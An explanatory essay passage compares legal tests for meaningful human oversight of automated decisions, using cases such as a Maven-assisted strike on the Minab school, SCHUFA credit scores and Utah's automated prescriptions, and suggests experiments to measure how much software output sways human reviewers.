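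The Pentagon says the incident remains under investigation. It hadn't released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The public therefore doesn't know who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they had to consider it. No one has shown what would have happened without Maven. People compiling a list by hand might also have included the school because of the false database entry, but slower work might have given someone time to notice the playground.

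### What each test misses

The rules use three main tests: who takes the last step, whether that person can check the basis for it, and how far the software's output determines the result.

| Case | Last step | Checking the basis | Influence of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan refused because of a SCHUFA score | Bank | The bank can't see the formula | Decisive in almost all cases with low scores |
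| Treatment suggested by exempt software | Doctor | Possible, if there is time | Unknown unless someone measures it |
| Utah prescription after the first stage | Software | A physician may check afterwards | Decisive unless someone intervenes |
| Strike on the Minab school | A person, by most accounts | Possible in principle from recent images | Not established |

The first test is the easiest to enforce, because a log records whether a person or a program sent the final command. It works well for Utah's prescriptions, where it identifies the point at which the software's prescriptions reach patients without a person approving them. The UK adds the word "meaningful" because the test would otherwise treat the bank's refusal and the strike as human decisions, regardless of what the person knew.

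The second test fails when the basis is clear but false. A reviewer could easily have understood why the Minab site was on the list, since a database labeled it a military facility. As with the forged invoice, a reviewer also needs a source that the software didn't use.

The third test comes closest to what economists call real authority, and it can reveal control that a job title or a signature hides. But nobody can apply it reliably before a system is in use. It also doesn't distinguish harmful influence from useful influence, such as that of an accurate test result, which doctors should usually follow. A threshold like "draws strongly" also misses weak influence on a large scale. If a score changed only 2% of loan decisions, few people would call it decisive, but it would change the answer for 20,000 out of a million applicants.

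A bank could measure that influence by hiding the score from its loan officers in a random sample of applications and comparing the refusal rates. The Pentagon can't run this experiment on real strikes, but it could plant outdated records in an exercise and count how many of the resulting targets its staff reject.
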